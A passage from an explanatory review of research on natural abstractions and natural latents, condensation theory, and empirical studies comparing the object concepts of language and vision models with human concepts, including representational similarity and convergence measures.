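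The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob agree on how to divide what they observe into X₁ and X₂. This need not require a shared ontology, since the division can be as crude as the left and right halves of an image, or this morning and this afternoon. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* describes everyday concepts such as cars and trees as more complicated than a single natural latent, though the researchers still hoped to build them out of several.

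### One robot that touches and one that only looks

Alice and Bob need to agree only about X₁ and X₂. In the discussion of *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, a reader pointed out that AI systems can learn from variables that people can't learn much from. The reply was that the theory allows for this if the two minds make the same predictions about some part of the world. But the guarantee then covers only latents that connect the parts they both predict.

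Wentworth and Lorell do not apply the theorem to differences of body, so this example is ours. One robot has a camera and a gripper that can feel weight and warmth, while another has only a camera. They look at a series of mugs. Each mug is tall or squat, is made of heavy china or light plastic painted to look like china, and contains tea that is cold, lukewarm or hot enough to steam. All combinations are equally likely. The shared observables are two photographs of each mug, taken from opposite sides. Lighting and camera noise affect each photograph independently.

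Shape can be translated. Either photograph shows whether the mug is tall, so shape is redundant, and any latent that explains why the two photographs match must determine it. This holds even if the gripping robot learned about shape mainly by touch, as long as it feels the same difference between tall and squat.

The gripping robot's concept of weight can't be translated into the camera robot's concepts. Neither photograph reduces the 1 bit of uncertainty about whether the mug is heavy, so the camera robot needs no variable for weight. If the gripping robot lifted each mug twice, weight would be a natural latent between the two lifts, but the theorem doesn't apply to them because the camera robot makes no predictions about lifts. That alone wouldn't rule out a translation, but the lack of any information about weight in the photographs does.

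Warmth is partly translatable. Both photographs show whether the tea is steaming, so the camera robot must have a variable that separates steaming tea from the rest. But it can't see any difference between cold and lukewarm tea. If the three temperatures are equally likely, identifying the right one takes 1.58 bits of information. Seeing whether the tea is steaming provides 0.92 bits, which leaves 0.67 missing.

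Suppose someone sets each mug down twice on a soft cushion while both robots watch. A china mug usually leaves a deep dent and a plastic mug a shallow one. If each dent is misleading 1 per cent of the time, independently of the other, either dent alone leaves about 0.08 bits of uncertainty about the weight. The theorem then guarantees that the camera robot's latent determines the weight to within 0.16 bits. If each dent is misleading 10 per cent of the time, the bound rises to 0.94 bits out of a possible 1, which guarantees almost nothing. With reliable dents, weight becomes translatable even though the camera robot still cannot lift anything.

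A missing sense therefore creates an untranslatable concept only if the property leaves no reliable trace in anything the other system can predict. Speech can provide such a trace. If the gripping robot says "heavy" every time it lifts a certain mug, a listener who predicts its words needs some variable to account for the consistency. This may be part of how people born blind learn about colour, and how text-trained models learn about properties they have never sensed. The theorem applies only to translating the information, not to what lifting a heavy mug feels like.

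### Where the guarantee runs out

Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that a natural latent does not always exist. An exact one exists only if some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂, and X₁ and X₂ are otherwise independent. The heights of two sisters don't meet this condition, because they are related but neither height reveals exactly what the sisters have in common. Many kinds of object may not meet it either. A vessel's handle, size and usual contents are loosely correlated, but a handle alone doesn't distinguish a mug from a teacup or a jug. The theorem may therefore give more reason to expect different systems to converge on a particular mug's shape than on the category of mugs.

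The theorem tolerates small errors in mediation and redundancy, but it also assumes that Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions about the observables. The authors concede that the result can fail if they agree only approximately. Suppose that Bob allows a one-in-a-million chance of an event that Alice rules out. Their predictions are almost identical, but if describing the outcome of that event would take a million bits, the tiny chance adds a whole bit to Bob's average uncertainty. This is a problem in practice because a machine that predicts something better than people do does not agree with them exactly. The authors say that another version of the theory, which uses the lengths of computer programs instead of probabilities, works better when agreement is approximate.

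A flaw found in a related proof is a reason to check proofs in this field carefully. Once we have seen one large batch of coin flips, we learn little more about the coin's bias from another. The bias is not strictly redundant, though, because no finite batch reveals it exactly. Wentworth and Lorell call latents with this weaker property stochastic and strictly redundant ones deterministic. In 2025, they announced a proof that wherever a good stochastic natural latent exists, a reasonably good deterministic one does too. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen describe how they set out to improve the result and found a fatal flaw after about 20 hours of work. The original announcement, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, now carries a note that one step was invalid.

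In *Redux*, Lorell (2026) gives a new proof of the claim, which he produced with the help of language models and checked in Lean, a programming language for verifying mathematics. It shows that the deterministic latent's total error is at most 1,771 times the stochastic one's. Contributors soon reduced that factor to 96 and showed that it can't go below 1.948. With a factor of 96, a stochastic latent with a total error of 0.001 bits guarantees a deterministic one with an error below 0.1 bits. If the stochastic latent's error is 0.05 bits, the bound rises to 4.8 bits, which is too weak to be useful for most simple concepts. The theorems in *Natural Latents* all use the strict definition, so the withdrawn proof never affected them.

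### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable that all the observables share, but people's concepts come in layers. Some facts about a kitchen concern everything in it, others only the crockery, and others a single mug. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) deals with many latents at once.

*Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains its theory using the example of an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions from a known list. The answers are in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of the visitor's questions, and the aim is to minimize the total text he fetches. If fluid mechanics and population dynamics both rely on differential equations, putting the equations in a separate notebook with both tags means the clerk doesn't fetch them twice for a visitor who asks about both subjects.

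In the mathematical version, the notebooks are latent variables and the answers are "given variables". For any set of questions, the score is the sum of the entropies of the latents the clerk has to fetch, each measured given that he has already read the more widely shared ones. The score can't be lower than the entropy of the answers. If it equals that entropy for every set of questions, the system of latents is a perfect condensation.

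*A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) shows how this favours some models over others that predict equally well. The data are 36 points in four clusters, which form two groups. One model predicts each point from all earlier points. It scores perfectly on some sets of points but very badly on most, because it requires fetching many irrelevant points. A model with variables for the cluster centres, the group centres and the clusters' common shape does much better on most sets.

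Eisenstat's objectivity theorem is, roughly, that two good condensations of the same given variables must correspond to each other. If both are perfect, any latent in one system, together with all the more widely shared latents above it, determines the matching bundle in the other. Gillen and Chiang prove that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case, in which a single latent contributes to every observable.

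The correspondence is looser when the condensations are imperfect. *Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) discusses a random walk, in which a point moves one step up or down at each moment. One observer might summarise the walk by its position halfway through, then halfway through each half, and so on, while another divides it at different moments. Their latents do not match one to one, but a few of one observer's latents are enough to estimate each of the other's with reasonable confidence. Similarly, two minds with different bodies might each need a few of their own concepts to translate one of the other's.

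Eisenstat's remarks about vision suggest that ordinary objects may be hard to derive from the theory. He imagines one latent for a tree's position and orientation, and smaller ones for its branches. The tree's latent is hard to separate cleanly from the others because an observer also has to look at the branches to learn the tree's approximate shape. He suspects that the colours at different points of a scene often can't be condensed in the near-perfect way that yields the theory's strongest results. Demski adds that the theory ignores how much computation is needed, and that its rule for fetching notebooks is somewhat artificial.

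The theory also depends on the choice of given variables. Demski interprets them as the questions an agent wants to answer. In *Condensation and Relevance* (2026), he notes that condensation and natural latents both assume from the start that two agents share a few variables. He shows how the choice can matter using a version of condensation that works on written records instead of probabilities. If the given variables are single flips of a biased coin, recording each one takes at least one symbol, so a latent for the bias saves no space. If they are long strings of flips, the latent does save space, and the theory recovers it.

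Goals affect translation in the same way, because they determine which questions a system needs to answer. The objectivity theorem applies to two ways of organising the answers to the same questions, so it doesn't guarantee that the sweeping robot's concepts correspond to those of the robot that collects crockery, even if their bodies are identical. According to Demski, Eisenstat considers Wentworth's approach too objective, and is more interested in what agents have in common than in a universally correct description of the world. But Demski observes that Eisenstat's mathematics determines a correct set of latents once the given variables are fixed, provided a good condensation exists.

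### Do abstractions depend on the observer?

Critics of the natural abstraction hypothesis argue that abstractions depend mostly on the observer. *Abstractions are not Natural* gives the hypothetical example of two systems that explore the same world, one with a colour camera and the other with a black-and-white one. Only the first forms a concept of blue. A defender of the hypothesis would probably attribute this difference to the camera, but the essay suggests that any given abstraction could be removed by changing a system's sensors in this way.

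In a second example, two systems with the same senses play a game on a grid of six by six pixels, and can turn each pixel black or white. One scores points for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half. The other scores points for white pixels around the rim and black ones in the middle. Because both have too little memory to store a separate rule for every pixel, the first will probably form concepts of top and bottom, and the second of rim and middle. The essay concludes that if the hypothesis holds only for systems with similar senses, surroundings, constraints and goals, it comes close to the trivial claim that identical systems have identical concepts.

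A defender replied beneath the essay that systems with different sensors can still converge, but that this takes more capability. People can't see infrared or radio waves, yet both became useful concepts once people could build instruments to detect them. For the two robots, an instrument adds a shared observable. The defender also said the systems don't need similar goals, as long as their goals and surroundings reward general-purpose abilities and the systems actually acquire those abilities. Narrower systems may use only some of the natural abstractions. Another commenter suggested putting both players on the same board, where each would have to learn the other's concepts to predict the other's moves.

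These replies are reasonable, but they make the hypothesis harder to test, because its defenders can always say that a system missing a concept is not yet capable enough. They also limit the original claim, because on this view a narrow system such as a handless floor-cleaning robot need not share many human concepts.

A reader raised a human example in comments on Wentworth's original post. Traditional Polynesian navigators track a voyage by picturing a third island, besides the ones they are sailing from and to, and following its position relative to the stars. Some Western anthropologists thought this island was an emergency refuge, although it is sometimes entirely imaginary. The navigators struggled with maps that show the sea from above. Both groups had human bodies and dealt with the same ocean, so different tools and methods were enough to produce different concepts. Later anthropologists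 did work out what the navigators meant. The example therefore counts against the idea that people converge on the same concepts without trying, but it leaves translation possible.

A reply in the same comments makes a more testable prediction, that natural abstractions form a roughly discrete set. On this view, some minds may lack the concept of snow, but two minds that have it won't have slightly different versions with endless others in between. Gradual changes to a system's body should then usually leave a concept unchanged and occasionally make it appear or disappear, whereas the critics' view implies that its boundaries should often shift a little with each change. In Feng and colleagues' study of body size, the boundary between things to grasp and things to sit on moved when people imagined being as small as a cat. That seems to fit the critics' view better, though the boundary concerned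 uses of objects, and the study's size classes were too coarse to show whether the shift was gradual. Researchers could test whether such boundaries shift gradually by training otherwise identical robots in a range of sizes.

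## How human are the object concepts of language models?

A text-only language model has never handled an object, but it has learned to predict the words of people who have. Researchers have tested how much of the human ontology a model acquires this way, mostly by adapting tests that psychologists designed for people. Language models look quite human when they sort familiar objects, less so when they rate how people use their bodies, and least of all when they describe abstract concepts freely.

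### Which is the odd one out?

In one common test, a person sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. In an example from *VICE* (2022), the objects are a suit, a flamingo and a car. Picking the flamingo means judging the suit and the car to be the most similar pair, perhaps because people make both. The person doesn't have to explain the choice or rate how similar the objects are. The third object also provides a context for comparing the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) points out that people might pair a tomato with milk when the third object is a table, since both are food, but perhaps not when the third object is wine.

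THINGS, the standard collection for this test, contains 1,854 objects, which form about a billion possible triplets. About 12,340 people have made 4.7 million choices, which cover less than half of one per cent of the triplets, so researchers use a statistical method to predict the rest. The method gives every object a list of numbers and adjusts the lists until they predict the choices people made. Suppose each list has only two entries, one for drinking and one for tools, and a mug has (3, 1), a teacup (3, 0) and a hammer (0, 3). We calculate how similar two objects are by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. This gives 9 for the mug and teacup, 3 for the mug and hammer, and 0 for the teacup and hammer, so the hammer is the odd one out. The method allows no negative entries and favours zeros, which makes it easier for people to work out what each entry stands for.

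Researchers can ask a language model the same question they ask people: which of three objects is the odd one out? *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025) instead compares the model's internal states for the three objects, finds the two that are most similar, and counts the remaining object as the model's choice. Random guessing would match a person's choice a third of the time.

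### Comparing two tables of distances

Representational similarity analysis compares how a person and a model arrange a whole set of items. Suppose a person rates four objects from 0 to 5, first for how much people use their hands with each one, then for how much people use their mouths. She gives a mug 4 and 4, a whistle 2 and 5, a hammer 5 and 0, and a football 1 and 0. A model gives the mug 4 and 1, the whistle 3 and 4, the hammer 5 and 0, and the football 2 and 0. If we plot each object as a point, using its two ratings as coordinates, we can measure the distance between any two objects and rank the pairs of objects from nearest to farthest.

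| Pair | Person's distance | Person's rank | Model's distance | Model's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug and whistle | 2.2 | 1 | 3.2 | 4 |
| Hammer and football | 4.0 | 2 | 3.0 | 3 |
| Mug and hammer | 4.1 | 3 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Mug and football | 5.0 | 4 | 2.2 | 2 |
| Football and whistle | 5.1 | 5 | 4.1 | 5 |
| Hammer and whistle | 5.8 | 6 | 4.5 | 6 |

The two sets of ranks have a correlation of 0.49, and most of the disagreement is about the mug. In the person's ratings, the mug is nearest the whistle, because people put both to their mouths, while in the model's ratings it is nearest the hammer, because both are things to hold.

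A model could get a perfect score even if its ratings differed from the person's. If it gave the person's ratings but swapped those for hands and mouths, all six distances would stay the same and the correlation would be 1, even though the model would have rated hammers as things people hold in their mouths. Researchers therefore also need to compare the ratings one property at a time.

### Four models rate 4,442 words

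*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) made both comparisons for about 4,442 English words. The human ratings came from two existing collections. For the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words on properties not tied to a particular sense or limb, such as how pleasant, exciting or large a thing is. For the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how strongly they experience things through six senses, including sensations inside the body, and through actions of the foot or leg, hand or arm, mouth or throat, torso and head. Four models also rated the words. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM had learned from text alone, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also learned from images.

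When the researchers asked the model how much it experienced something by sensing or moving, it kept replying that it had no biological body, so they had to change the instructions to ask how much "human beings" experience it that way.

Because people's ratings differ, the researchers tested whether each model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with one another on each property. They found no evidence of a shortfall in 16 of 28 comparisons for non-sensorimotor properties, 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for actions. All six such results for the senses and actions came from GPT-4. It agreed with individuals somewhat more than they agreed with one another on sight, touch and actions of the hand or arm.

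Each person's ratings include quirks and careless answers, while a model that has learned from many writers may give something closer to the average opinion. This could explain the result, since the average would agree with most individuals better than another individual does. The standard is therefore lenient, but the models still usually missed it for senses and actions. Sample sizes don't explain this. Each non-sensorimotor property had 22,730 pairs of people, while each sense had only 105 and each body part 196. A shortfall is harder to detect with fewer pairs, so the smaller samples should have made it easier for models to pass on senses and actions.

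The models were also weak on actions in a representational similarity analysis. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored only about 0.02 lower on the senses than on non-sensorimotor properties, but about 0.21 lower on actions. The Google models scored more than 0.2 lower on both the senses and actions.

Xu and colleagues studied the effect of images by comparing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, and Gemini with PaLM. GPT-4 and Gemini, which had learned from images, improved most on properties whose human ratings correlate with those for sight, such as touch and how easily people can picture a thing. This correlation with sight accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in improvement across properties for the OpenAI pair, and 26 per cent for the Google pair. But the models in each pair probably differed in much besides images, and the companies disclose too little about training for anyone to isolate the cause.

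The team offers two explanations for the weakness on actions. People may seldom write about movements they take for granted, or concepts of action may depend on having a body that moves. People born without arms recognise arm movements as efficiently as others do, which counts somewhat against the second explanation, although they have watched arms all their lives and can move the rest of their bodies.

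### What has changed in newer models?

The GPT ratings date from mid-2023. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, which were at the frontier in early 2026. It used a different set of human ratings, covering 751 nouns and 14 properties, so it is not an exact repeat of the earlier experiment.

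For sensory properties such as colour, sound and taste, the three frontier models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.85 to 0.88. The gap that Xu and colleagues found for the senses seems largely to have closed, at least when a model answers direct questions. For motion, however, the correlations were only 0.12 to 0.43, and larger models don't reliably do better. In Google's Gemma family, going from 4 billion to 27 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts in training) raised the sensory correlation from −0.09 to 0.70 and the motion correlation from 0.49 to 0.61. In two other families, the motion correlation fell as the models grew. But the test's only question about motion concerns self-motion in general, so it doesn't measure how well these models understand what people do with their hands.

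### Knowing how people experience things, and using that knowledge

Chlapanis and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether models also use such properties when nobody mentions them. They gave each model 293 abstract nouns and asked for the first four properties or situations that came to mind. The instructions included "hug, friends, joy, sun" as an example for "sympathy". A hug counts as sensorimotor, friends as social, joy as an internal state, and the sun as only a verbal association. They calculated the share of each word's properties in each group and compared these shares with people's answers in an earlier study.

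Internal states appeared in about 33 per cent of people's answers, but in only 8 to 14 per cent of answers from the three frontier models. Verbal associations appeared in 26 per cent of people's answers and 45 to 48 per cent of those models' answers. None of the 21 models had a correlation with people above 0.38, whereas the correlation between two groups of people would be an estimated 0.97. The models resembled one another much more than they resembled people.

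The gap between rating and describing remains when both tests use the same words. On the 93 words and three groups of properties that the tests shared, the models averaged 78 per cent of the highest score that human disagreement allows when they rated words, but only 32 per cent when they described them. Asking for twelve properties instead of four didn't close the gap, and neither did using a larger model. Telling the frontier models to answer like an ordinary person raised the best correlation only to 0.34. Telling them to recall personal experiences made all three models' answers less like people's.

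Mugs are concrete, so the paper's results for 119 concrete words are more relevant here. In a second experiment with different categories, the best model reached a correlation of 0.53 on concrete words and 0.37 on abstract ones. The paper concludes that the gap is specific to abstract concepts. But people's answers on concrete words had a ceiling of 0.92, so the models still describe objects rather differently from people.

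Questionnaire ratings show what a model knows about the human ontology, but its own ontology is the one it uses. A model can know that people experience mugs through their hands and mouths without using this to classify mugs or predict what will happen to them. Similarly, a zoologist could accurately rate how strongly a bat experiences a moth, a wall and a pond through echoes without sorting anything by echo in her own life. The difference could have practical effects. A household assistant might say, when asked, that a full mug of tea is hot to hold, but fail to consider this when it plans how to hand the mug to a child.

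However, free description is only one kind of use, and it partly reflects a style of answering. Companies usually finish training a model by teaching it to follow instructions. Chlapanis and colleagues found that two small models described concepts in a slightly more human way without this training. The correlation was 0.45 without it and 0.36 with it for one model, and 0.41 and 0.37 for the other.

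The team also examined the internal states of two Gemma models with sparse autoencoders, which break each state into many simpler features. For most of the 14 properties, they found a feature whose activity just before the model began its description correlated with people's ratings at 0.6 to 0.8. The models therefore had much of the relevant information. When the team strengthened such features in one of the models, it mentioned more properties of the matching kind, so the information can affect its descriptions, but it normally affects them less than it affects people's.

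An earlier study, *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023), found that models' concepts vary with the task, whereas people's are organised consistently. It estimated how people and models organised the same 30 items, once from the features they listed and once from their judgements of which items were most alike.

### Studies that find human-like objects

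Results tend to be more favourable when models judge which objects belong together. For *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) collected 4.7 million odd-one-out choices from models for the 1,854 THINGS objects. ChatGPT-3.5 worked from written descriptions and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 from pictures. The researchers used each model's choices to derive 66 numbers for every object, and found that people could interpret what the numbers stood for. Examples given in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) are "animal-related" and "fine-grained pattern". The numbers also matched patterns of activity in brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and places. According to Xinhua (2025), models that handle images as well as text made choices more consistent with people's.

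Du and colleagues conclude that the models' representations share fundamental similarities with human ones but are not identical. But their lists summarise the models' answers, so they might describe how a model responds to questions about similarity rather than how it represents objects at other times.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* by using the internal states of LLaMA3-70B, a model trained only to predict text, with no further training in answering questions. They gave it descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite", along with examples of other descriptions and the words they defined, and it had to supply the word. With 24 examples, it gave exactly the right word 89 per cent of the time. The researchers treated the internal state that the model formed from each description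 as its concept of the object.

These states predicted 52.4 per cent of people's odd-one-out choices, although people had chosen from pictures and the model had seen none. Because people disagree, no method could be expected to predict more than about 67.7 per cent. The model was therefore a little over half of the way from guessing to this limit. FastText, an older program that gives each word a fixed list of numbers based on the words around it, predicted 43.5 per cent, about 30 per cent of the way.

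The states did better on broad categories. If we place each object in the category whose average member it most resembles, we match the human category 90.6 per cent of the time. The states also predicted how people rank members of a category by a property, such as animals by speed, with a median correlation of 0.82 across 52 category-property pairs. The model did worst on odd-one-out choices that people based on colour or texture. Ningyu Xu and colleagues compare this with the finding that people born blind differ from sighted people in what they know about colour.

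Like Chlapanis and colleagues, they caution that a model may not use such representations when it writes ordinary text. Their method draws out a clear concept by giving the model a definition, and a passing mention of a mug in a story might not produce the same internal state.

### Do images make a model more human?

Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) ran the largest comparison of models and reached a different conclusion about images from Qihui Xu's and Du's teams. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, they asked 77 models to compare 128 objects such as a lion, a banjo and a car. Each model made 35,000 choices, which the researchers used to build a map of its objects in 30 dimensions. They rotated, shifted and scaled this map to fit the human one as closely as possible, then measured how much of the variation in the human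 map it explained.

Training on images made no overall difference to how human-like the models' maps were, and it was associated with slightly less human-like maps once the researchers accounted for other features of the models. Only a few of the 77 models had trained on images, so this estimate is uncertain. But Chlapanis and colleagues also found that in two pairs of related models, the text-only version gave more human-like ratings than the one that could process images. These results may be compatible with those of Xu and colleagues, since images could help with a few visual properties without making the whole arrangement of objects more human-like. Du's comparison also gave one model pictures as input, while Studdiford's test used only words.

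Instruction training was the best predictor of a human-like map. Such training may make a model's concepts more human, or models without it may be worse at following the test's instructions, which would add noise to their maps. General ability was an unreliable predictor. GPT-5.4's map was less human than those of some open models with much lower scores on a standard reasoning test, and FastText did notably well despite its simplicity. The maps were more human for furniture and containers than for animals and food, which suggests that mugs are among the easier cases.

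### Robins, penguins and typicality

Two people can agree that robins and penguins are both birds, and also that a robin is the more typical one. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer et al., 2025) tested whether more than 40 language models agree with people in both ways. The study used 1,049 items from classic psychology experiments, which people had sorted into 34 categories and rated for typicality.

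To find a model's categories, the researchers grouped the items whose internal representations were close together. On a scale where 0 is the agreement with human categories expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match, the models averaged about 0.55 at whichever layer of the network did best. BERT, a small model from 2018, reached 0.60, matching models a hundred times its size. To test typicality, the researchers measured, for example, whether "robin" was closer to "bird" than "penguin" was. For most models, the correlation with human ratings was below 0.2.

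On the grades of difference set out at the start, the models came fairly close to human boundaries but differed in detail. The typicality test assumes that a model would represent a typical bird by placing it near the word "bird", but the model might store typicality in some other way. Shani and colleagues also could not test closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude, because they needed access to internal representations.

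They also conclude that models compress information aggressively while people keep categories that are statistically inefficient but richer in meaning. This is less convincing, because their measure of efficiency rewards categories whose members lie close together in a model's representation space. The algorithm that produced the models' categories selects for the same property, which gave those categories an advantage over human ones.

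### Does language carry the ontology, or only reports of it?

We could read these results in two ways. Language may contain most of the human ontology of objects, so that a system that predicts what people say well enough comes to group objects as people do. Or models may have learned to reproduce what people report about their concepts, while using other groupings for most of their processing.

The internal states of LLaMA3-70B are good evidence for the first reading. Nobody had trained the model to answer questions about similarity, and the researchers did not ask it any, but its states still predicted many of the choices people made from pictures. Programs as simple as FastText also recover a good part of the human arrangement. The way people use words therefore seems to reflect the broad division of objects into animals, food, furniture and so on, and a model can learn this division without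 imitating anybody's answers.

The second reading fits the bodily properties better. When the model said it had no body, Qihui Xu's team had to ask it what human beings experience, so its answers were reports about people. GPT-4 made a similar kind of report when it placed a break in affordances at about human body size. *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* (Wu, Conde and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily a model can learn to give such reports. After GPT-4o-mini was fine-tuned on people's sensory and motor ratings of English words, its score on representational similarity analysis for other English words rose from 0.19 to 0.72, although it had gained no new senses or limbs.

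The model learned something more general than a list of answers. Training it on Dutch ratings raised its English score to 0.58. Those ratings covered only the senses, yet its score for actions also rose, from 0.11 to 0.35. But when Wu and colleagues trained the model on sensory information in a question-and-answer format, its ratings hardly improved. We would expect the format to matter less if the training had changed a concept that the model uses for every task, so a high score on ratings can come from practice at giving ratings.

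So the two readings may each be right about different parts of the human ontology. Models seem to learn the broad kinds of object well from language, and the evidence that they use these groupings includes more than their answers to direct questions. Such answers are most of the evidence about whether models know how things feel and what people do with them, and models use that knowledge less when they choose what to mention. More text might not change this, because people rarely write down what every reader already knows from having a body.

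All these tests also begin with nouns or pictures of single objects, so they can't show whether a model would pick out a mug from its surroundings if nobody had named it.

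## Do models trained on different senses converge on one representation?

A language model may group objects as people do only because people wrote its training text. A vision model trained on unlabelled photographs has no text to copy, so agreement between the two would be more striking. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) reports that the two kinds of model increasingly represent things in the same way. Research from 2026 supports a narrower claim, that image and text models share a broad arrangement of things but much less of the fine detail.

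### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues propose that neural networks with different data and training objectives are converging on one statistical model of the world, and that networks get closer to it as they grow and learn more tasks. They treat photographs and sentences as two kinds of shadow of the same world, as in Plato's allegory of the cave, where prisoners see only shadows and have to infer what casts them.

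"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect convergence. First, each extra task rules out some of the representations a network could use. Second, a larger network is more likely to be able to form the best representation, if there is one. Third, networks tend towards simple solutions, which should keep large ones from using needlessly complicated representations. The first reason resembles the argument that broad goals force systems to keep the same distinctions, and the third resembles Minsky's appeal to simplicity.

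They also describe an idealised world in which two senses must lead to the same representation. The world is a series of separate events, and a learner receives either a picture or a sentence for each one. It learns which observations tend to occur close together in time. For one family of learners, the best possible representation makes the similarity of two observations a and b equal, apart from a constant, to

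log [ P(a and b together) / (P(a) × P(b)) ].

If mugs appear near kettles five times as often as they would by chance, their similarity is log 5, or about 1.6, whether the events are recorded in pictures or words.

This argument assumes that each sense gives every event its own distinct observation, so that no information is lost. Real senses don't work like this, as Huh and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that when two senses carry different information, what the senses share limits how similar the resulting representations can become. Wentworth and Lorell's guarantee of translation likewise covers only what both systems predict.

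The team first compared 78 vision models. The ones that did well on many visual tasks arranged photographs similarly, while the weaker ones varied. The team then gave 1,024 images from Wikipedia to vision models and the images' captions to language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled the vision models' arrangement of the images. In a smaller study, arranging colours by how often they occur together in images, or by how often their names occur together in text, roughly reproduced the arrangement that people perceive.

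### Counting shared neighbours

Huh and colleagues measured similarity by mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. For each captioned photograph i, let V(i) be the k photographs that the vision model places nearest to it, and L(i) the k items whose captions the language model places nearest to its caption. The overlap for that item is the share of neighbours that appear on both lists:

overlap(i) = |V(i) ∩ L(i)| / k.

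The score is the average over all n items. Here is an invented example with five items and k = 2.

| Item | Nearest images | Nearest captions | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | Teacup, bucket | Teacup, kettle | 0.5 |
| Teacup | Mug, bucket | Mug, kettle | 0.5 |
| Kettle | Mug, bucket | Mug, teacup | 0.5 |
| Bucket | Mug, teacup | Spade, kettle | 0 |
| Spade | Bucket, kettle | Bucket, kettle | 1 |

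The vision model puts the bucket near the mug because they have similar shapes, while the language model puts it near the spade because people use them together. The average score is 0.5, which is what chance would produce. If two neighbours were picked at random from the other four items, half would match on average. In general, for k neighbours and n items, the chance score is k/(n − 1).

With 1,024 items and ten nearest neighbours per item (k = 10), the score expected by chance is about 0.01. The highest score between a language model and a vision model was 0.16, meaning that on average they shared fewer than two of an item's ten nearest neighbours. Huh and colleagues left open whether this score reflected strong similarity obscured by noise or weak similarity with much left to explain.

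Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, is a stricter measure that uses every pair of items. Each model produces a table of how similar any two items are, and researchers centre the table by subtracting averages. If K and L are the two centred tables, then

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √( Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ² ).

CKA runs from 0 to 1, and reaches 1 if the two representations differ only by a rotation and a uniform change of scale. Huh and colleagues found only a very weak trend toward convergence with CKA. They preferred neighbour overlap partly because it may not matter whether two models agree on exactly how similar two unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates.

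### Why larger models score higher by chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some of the apparent convergence comes from the size of the networks. A network's width, d, is how many numbers make up each internal state. The CKA of two unrelated representations is of the order of d/n, so it grows with width. If the states consist of independent random numbers, a rough calculation gives d/(n + d). With n = 1,024 items, this is 0.11 for states of 128 numbers and 0.8 for states of 4,096. Real states vary in fewer independent ways, which reduces the inflation but does not remove it. The chance score for neighbour overlap, k/(n − 1), doesn't depend on width.

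A second problem is that depth can inflate the similarity score. Nobody knows in advance which layers of two networks correspond, so researchers usually compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two networks of 12 layers allow 144 comparisons, and two of 48 layers allow 2,304. The best of 2,304 scores will tend to be higher than the best of 144, even if the networks have nothing in common.

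To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer match their images, then repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers. After many shuffles, they find the threshold τ that only 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceed. A real score s then becomes

(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if s is below the threshold. This is null calibration. For example, a raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30 shrinks to 0.14.

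Gröger and colleagues applied their calibration to 204 pairs of language and vision models, using the same kind of Wikipedia data as the original study. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA scores and language model capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the calibrated scores showed no systematic rise with model size. For neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85, though the models did not agree on the distances between neighbours. The team therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which things are near each other but not on one overall arrangement. On this account, better models increasingly agree that a mug belongs near a teacup, without agreeing on how near, or on how far both are from a bicycle.

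Others dispute how local this agreement is. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, argue that Gröger's comparison varied more than scale, because the local measure depends only on which items are related, while the global ones also depend on how strongly. For each model, they drew the shortest network of links that joins all the items, then counted the links that two models shared. This overlap remained after calibration and generally rose with capability, but both the overlap and its rise weakened when the lengths of the links had to match too. They conclude that relations converge even at the global scale, but that distances converge much less. However, such a network always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) reports that these links make up about 88 per cent of those that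 image and text models share, so the measure may mostly detect local agreement. The same paper reports that calibrated CKA still trends upwards when the data are prepared as the original team prepared them, and it describes global convergence as an open question.

### From a thousand items to fifteen million

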